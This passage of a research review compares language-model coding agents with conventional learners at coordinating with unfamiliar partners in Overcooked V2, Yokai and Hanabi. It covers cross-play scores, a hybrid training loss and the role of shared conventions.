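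The table gives average scores from six runs of each of the two most capable models. For comparison, the first column gives the best cross-play score of any conventionally trained agent in the study, including agents trained with varied populations of partners:

| Kitchen | Best conventional method: cross-play | GPT-6 Astra: self-play | GPT-6 Astra: cross-play | Claude Fable 5.1: self-play | Claude Fable 5.1: cross-play |
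|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 112 | 198 | 191 | 200 | 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 62 | 213 | 211 | 212 | 203 |
| Grounded, simple | 46 | 138 | 137 | 134 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 83 | 152 | 150 | 158 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 7 | 161 | 155 | 174 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 23 | 214 | 177 | 231 | 218 |

The comparison doesn't include off-belief learning or a high entropy bonus, so we don't know how well either would do in these kitchens. But the lead over the methods in the table is very large, and largest in the test-time kitchens, where a fixed code can't succeed.

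One cook program written by Claude Fable 5.1 considers 17 explanations of its partner's behaviour, such as "standing on the left means the first recipe" or "the partner isn't signalling at all". It updates their probabilities from how the partner's signals change around each delivery. The matching informed player never changes its signalling code, so the two can't both reverse at once.

Other programs adapt in both roles. An informed player written by GPT-6 Astra remembers which ingredient the cook added after each signal and reuses the signals that had the right effect. If the cook's responses change, it starts again. GPT-6 Astra's cook takes a new signal halfway through a dish to mean that it is making the wrong thing. One program by Claude Fable 5.1 tries another code if the pot stays empty for 20 steps, up to four times a game. Another offers the informed player a plate so that this player,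 who can see the recipe, chooses the dish.

Adaptation of this kind still fails in some pairings. In the wide test-time kitchen, programs by Claude Opus 5 averaged 209 when paired with themselves but 120 when paired with programs from other runs. Weaker models did much worse. GPT-5.6 Luna's programs averaged 67 with themselves and 4 across runs, so many of them could hardly do the task.

In Yokai, the coding agents outscored every conventional method in cross-play. With nine cards and perfect memory, GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.3 across runs and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 7.0, compared with 4.8 for Other-Play. When players had to remember the cards themselves, the two models averaged 6.5 and 6.9 respectively, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people. Both models averaged 8.0 in the 16-card version, where self-play agents had scored 0.

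The training feedback came only from self-play, but the models sometimes tested their programs for play with strangers anyway. The logs show Claude Fable 5.1 writing alternative partners with different habits and checking its program against them. A conventional learner can practise only with the partners its designers provide.

The goal in the instructions also influenced whether the models wrote private codes or avoided them. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead, the more capable models scored higher in self-play, but the gap between self-play and cross-play widened.

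### Written conventions and hybrid policies in Hanabi

The coding agents were less successful in Hanabi, where conventional agents already score above 24 in cross-play. Chirra and colleagues also tried giving the models a written description of the most basic H-group conventions, with examples. They then trained neural networks to follow the resulting programs:

| Policy | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play | With human-proxy bots | With Will-Hanabi |
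|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, given the conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Network guided by Claude Fable 5.1's program | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

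The written conventions made a large difference with Will-Hanabi, the program that follows the same rules, but little difference with the human-proxy bots, where Claude Fable 5.1's score fell by about a point. The bots imitate people who combine basic and advanced conventions in different ways, so strictly following the basic rules may not work well with them.

Chirra and colleagues suspect that the programs fall short of trained networks because it is hard to write code that keeps track of everything a long series of hints implies. A network with memory can learn this from billions of moves, but it can't read a description of conventions. They therefore trained a network by self-play with an added error term:

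$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hybrid}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a_{\text{code}} \mid h)\big].$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}}$ is the usual self-play error, and $a_{\text{code}}$ is the move the written program would make after history $h$. The second term is small when the network gives that move a high probability. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the network learns to mostly follow the program's conventions but can depart from them when another move scores better. Dizdarević and colleagues trained their human-proxy bots similarly, penalizing departures from human play, but they used about 100,000 recorded games where this method uses a written description.

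The hybrid networks scored about as well as the best conventional methods in self-play and cross-play. They also had the highest scores with both kinds of human-like partner, and with Will-Hanabi they scored higher than the 21.05 that Will-Hanabi averaged with a copy of itself. Chirra and colleagues report hybrids only for programs based on the written conventions, so we can't tell how much a program without those conventions would have helped.

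The hybrids also learned the finesse, in which a hint to one player prompts another to play a card that nobody has pointed out. In three-player games, ordinary self-play agents never started a finesse when they had the chance. GPT-6 Astra's programs did so 43% of the time once they had the conventions, and the networks guided by them did so 58%. In larger games, however, the networks weren't always better partners than the programs. With five players, they averaged 20.03 with Will-Hanabi, compared with 20.91 for the programs alone.

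### Language models as players

Hayler and colleagues had reached a much more negative conclusion with older models. They used nine small games, each with a single coordination problem, to test models that chose each move themselves and models that wrote a whole policy in one attempt. When choosing each move themselves, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed in seven of the nine games.

In the cat-and-dog game, the best choice for strangers is to pay to show the animal. As Alice, GPT-5.2 did so about 75% of the time. When the researchers told it that Bob was an identical copy of itself, it did so only about 5% of the time and acted as if the copy would share its code. But it had no consistent code and turned on the light regardless of the animal, so Bob learned nothing from the light.

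More capable models weren't reliably better. The small models Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think found the best policy, while much larger models didn't. Asking for more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 show the animal more often, but made some smaller models more likely to wrongly assume a shared convention. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the animal far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

The models that wrote policies often based their codes on alphabetical order. "Cat" comes before "dog" and "off" before "on", so one natural code uses "off" for the cat. But many programs used "on" for the cat, and the researchers found that the models differed on the order itself. Even a strict alphabetical rule would not hold across languages, because in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

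Names can also help agents coordinate. In one small game with two equally good codes, the programs nearly always matched A with 1 and C with 2, and scored more than agents that ignore names and take the safe option. But the models did not all choose the same lever in another game, where one lever paid 1.01, slightly more than the others, and another was marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-paying lever, and other models switched between the two.

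Hayler and colleagues gave all the models the same short set of principles, such as avoiding signals that an equally good convention could replace. This reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But the principles made the models too cautious in games where they needed to form a convention during play, and they kept choosing the safe option.

Chirra and colleagues' much better results come partly from newer models and partly from testing and revision. They compared programs written in one attempt with the final versions, using three models in ten environments, and revision improved cross-play in 25 of the 30 comparisons. Even without revision, GPT-6 Astra beat the best conventional method in nine of the ten environments.

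The kind of task may matter too. GPT-5.6 Sol seldom gave up points to show the animal in the cat-and-dog game, but the programs it wrote from a single prompt, without tools or testing, averaged 130 points across runs in the simple grounded kitchen. Pressing the recipe button in the kitchen loses 5 points and a correct dish earns 20, whereas showing the animal loses the same 5 points, which is half the prize. Hayler and colleagues found that the models were reluctant to give up those points in the cat-and-dog game, and the smaller relative loss in the kitchen may have made the safe choice easier to accept.

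### How much common ground pretraining supplies

Language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing before they see a game. Chirra and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens or describe their coordination problems, yet its programs did better than every conventional method. Claude Fable 5.1 could name all six. No model could draw any of the layouts exactly.

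The researchers also designed two new kitchens. Averaged across runs, the four models they tested scored between 45 and 69 in one kitchen and between 59 and 77 in the other, while self-play agents scored 31 and 36. Because the kitchens were new, memorised solutions can't explain these scores, but the comparison includes no method designed for playing with unfamiliar partners.

More general knowledge could still help two programs agree, because a shared sense of what is natural gives them a good first guess, which they can correct during the game. The reworded prompts kept the game's numbering and directions, so the first recipe and the left side of the kitchen were the same for everyone. One of Claude Fable 5.1's informed players stands on the left for the first recipe and on the right for the second. GPT-6 Astra wrote one that starts with the code that best matches the layout and changes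 it if the cook responds wrongly.

In the label-free problem that Treutlein and colleagues defined, the designers have no common names, so this first guess would be useless. Giving each run its own random numbering of recipes and directions would show how much the programs depend on that guess, but Chirra and colleagues don't report such a test. The programs' success in the test-time kitchens suggests that they could recover from many mismatches, but it doesn't show how often their first guesses already agreed.

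The experiments come closer to the other setting that Treutlein and colleagues proposed, in which designers share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds. Two different models meet this condition, apart from what they learned from similar text, but two runs of the same model don't, because they share all its parameters. Programs written by different models also worked well together in Overcooked V2 and Yokai, and scored higher than the best conventional cross-play results. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were the best mixed pair.

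Common ground is useful with human partners, and there is no reason to exclude it. Without a description of the H-group conventions, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.87 with Will-Hanabi, while level-4 off-belief agents averaged 5.19. The model had probably learned many of the conventions already, since it earned 86% of the points for explaining them and 69% for applying them. GPT-5.6 Sol explained them almost as well but earned only 42% for applying them, and its programs averaged 7.42. Chirra and colleagues note that people also rely on a shared understanding of what actions mean when they work with strangers. An agent that learns only from the rules of a game lacks that understanding.
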